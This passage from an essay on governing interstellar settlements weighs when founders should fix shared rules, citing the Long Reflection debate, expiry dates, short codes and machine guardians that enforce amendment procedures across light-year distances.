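On Earth, people enforce even an unamendable clause. Judges can reinterpret it, and citizens can replace the whole constitution. If a machine enforced the 1861 clause around another star, people there might not be able to do either.

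A simple calculation suggests how to balance the two dangers. Suppose the founders have a 20 per cent chance of writing a serious mistake into the rules, and a faction has a 1 per cent chance each century of capturing the rules for good while they stay easy to change. If the founders fix the rules on the first day, the risk of a permanent mistake is 20 per cent. If they leave the rules open for 10,000 years, the risk of capture is 63 per cent. But if the chance that a mistake remains halves every two centuries, leaving the rules open for six centuries and then fixing them reduces the total risk to about 8 per cent.

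The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why founders might keep rules flexible at first and make them harder to change later, provided that people find mistakes faster than factions seize power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar sequence: a society first makes itself stable enough to deliberate, then becomes more certain of its values over hundreds of years. A small ruling group could use the same sequence for its own benefit.

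### Deciding before departure

The centuries when the rules can still be changed are most useful while everyone can take part in one debate. Within the orbit of Neptune, the messages for a vote take only half a day, so the strongest way to keep choices open is to correct the rules before any ship leaves for another star.

Toby Ord calls such a period the Long Reflection. In the passage of *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity first secures its survival and then takes its time to decide what it truly wants. MacAskill, quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, imagines a period in which extinction risks are already close to zero. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

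Delay would sacrifice little territory. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a million-year delay would lose one part in 5,000. Assuming the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, even that delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.02 percentage points.

Waiting on Earth for a thousand years would carry about a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that ends civilisation for good, based on Ord's estimate of natural risk of one in 10,000 per century. That is 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. Settling the Solar System first would remove most of this risk, since no asteroid or volcano could destroy every habitat. It might not help against a neutron star or black hole passing through, which Ćirković gives as an example of a very unlikely danger that only space settlement could reduce.

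Delay would also deprive people of whatever good lives they could have lived among the stars in the meantime. Ćirković warns that sceptical arguments could leave human flourishing in space "delayed or prevented", and another species might settle the stars instead. He was answering Torres's call to postpone settlement for as long as possible, so his warning applies most strongly to an indefinite delay. To avoid that, the law could allow departures after, say, a thousand years unless those who wanted to keep everyone at home won a two-thirds vote to extend the wait.

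Hanson calls the idea "spectacularly bad" and worries that whoever enforces the wait could impose their own values. A comment in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes his view to a difference in values, saying that he has little interest in steering the distant future by present standards, but this does not address his worry about enforcement. Long discussion might also favour the ideas that spread best over those that are true, and people who have known only one star may be poor judges of how to live around others. A few test settlements would help with the last problem, but each would need its own rules before its settlers left.

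Getting everyone to wait may be the hardest part. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that serious delays sometimes require more agreement between countries than is feasible, because companies and governments have strong reasons to expand into space. It describes agreeing beforehand on how to allocate property and restrict weapons as more promising.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes adding a clause to new space laws that would allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for science. Other restrictions might start only when the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. Neither measure would require anyone to stop what they are doing now. Countries might accept such terms more easily today, while interstellar travel seems remote, than when one of them has a ship ready.

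### Short codes

A short common code needs fewer amendments. If each rule has a 1 per cent chance per century of needing amendment, a code of three rules has about a 3 per cent chance of needing at least one amendment in a century, while a code of a hundred rules has about a 63 per cent chance. Each settlement could change its other laws without asking anyone.

Short rules, however, leave more to interpretation. In the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, a critic calls bans on slavery and torture poorly defined and "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with fanatical settlers. Another participant suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. This would protect later choice more directly, because founders could not casually sign away their descendants' power to amend the rules. But a guardian would have to judge how much understanding was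 enough.

### Expiry dates

MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". In a modern example, Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Forethought credits the temporary start with helping to bring in countries other than the United States.

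The time needed for a renewal vote limits how soon a law shared by star systems can expire. Even if voting began on the day the law took effect, ballots and results would take 2R years to travel between the centre and a system R light-years away, so Jefferson's 19-year expiry period would work only within 9.5 light-years of the centre. At 50 light-years, the period would have to be at least a century. Each system could renew the law for itself, but their laws would then gradually diverge.

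The charter would also have to say what happens if no result arrives. If the law lapsed, someone could abolish it by jamming the transmission, but if it continued, the expiry date would have little effect.

Forethought proposes an expiry condition that the guardians could apply without receiving a message. They could switch themselves off once people had settled all reachable stars and the galaxies had lost contact, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach another. Forethought thinks most lives might come after that point, and so be free of the guardians' surveillance. Even fewer people would live under surveillance if civilisation first lay dormant for billions of years.

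This would help neighbours within a galaxy less. The galaxies in our group will never lose contact, and even in an isolated galaxy, one star system could start vacuum decay and destroy all the others. If that danger is real, the guardians would have to remain until something other than distance removed it.

### Stability with exceptions

Machines could also block every change to the code except those brought about by something the founders endorse, such as a vote or moral reflection. Forethought acknowledges that this would need some of the same methods as fixing values forever, so the founders would have to take care not to block progress along with unwanted changes.

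Because of the distances between settlements, the founders would also have to decide which changes each settlement could make on its own. A settlement might be allowed to rewrite its own constitution at any time. It might also be allowed to tighten the common code as soon as it received evidence of a new danger, but to loosen it only after a vote of the whole union. Warnings would then take effect as soon as they arrived, and one captured settlement could not weaken the others' protections.

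Local governments could abuse this by declaring anything they disliked dangerous. Each local addition might therefore lapse after 200 years unless the union confirmed it. That leaves enough time for a vote, which would take 150 years across a radius of 50 light-years.

Moral reflection is harder to use as an endorsed cause than voting is. Two settlements could apply the same procedure to different evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and a guardian would have to decide whether either had made a mistake. Votes are easier to check, though whoever creates new minds may be able to choose who votes.

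Any such arrangement needs machines that can reliably distinguish an endorsed change from an imitation of one. If the founders cannot build them, they should send fewer binding rules with the first ships and spend longer correcting those rules before departure.
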